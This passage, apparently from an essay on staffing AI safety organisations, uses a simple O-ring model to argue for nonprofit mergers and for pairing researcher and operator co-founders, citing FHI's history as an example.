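Mergers reduce the number of senior operators the field needs. Suppose ten nonprofits each want a head of operations, but only six good ones are available. If four pairs of nonprofits merge, six organisations remain and each can have one. Merging two of the five-person training programmes from the earlier example would give every function a backup and raise the chance of covering them all from 77 to 99 per cent. This assumes that one person can run a function for both programmes while a colleague is away.

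People in the merged organisation also need to agree on what counts as good work, which FHI and the philosophy faculty did not. The Centre for the Governance of AI split off from FHI, and Sandberg says it was very successful as an independent organisation. Two fellowships that teach the same subjects and compete for the same mentors are therefore better candidates for a merger than two groups that are merely small. Even then, the field loses an independent organisation that might have tried something different.

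New organisations can deal with the problem earlier if their founders have different skills. Suppose two researchers each have a research skill of 0.9 and an operations skill of 0.4, and two operators have the reverse. If output is research skill times operations skill, two researchers who start an organisation together produce 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and so do two operators. If each researcher instead starts one with an operator, each organisation produces 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is still clustering in the O-ring sense, because people who are excellent at their own jobs work together.

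Such pairs may be uncommon because of how people currently become founders. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people usually need credibility to get into an incubator or to get funding for a new organisation, and they mostly gain that credibility through research careers. An incubator could accept a pair in which only one founder has a research record, and judge the other on her management record.

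The operator's skill is useful only if her partner lets her use it. If the researcher in one of these pairs insists on making half of the operational decisions, the average skill applied to those decisions falls from 0.9 to 0.65, and the organisation's output falls from 0.81 to about 0.59. FHI's senior staff discussed a similar division, in which Bostrom would direct the research and a chief executive would manage the institute, but only in its troubled last years, and they never carried it out. Founders can more easily agree on who makes which decisions at the start, before either is used to making them all.
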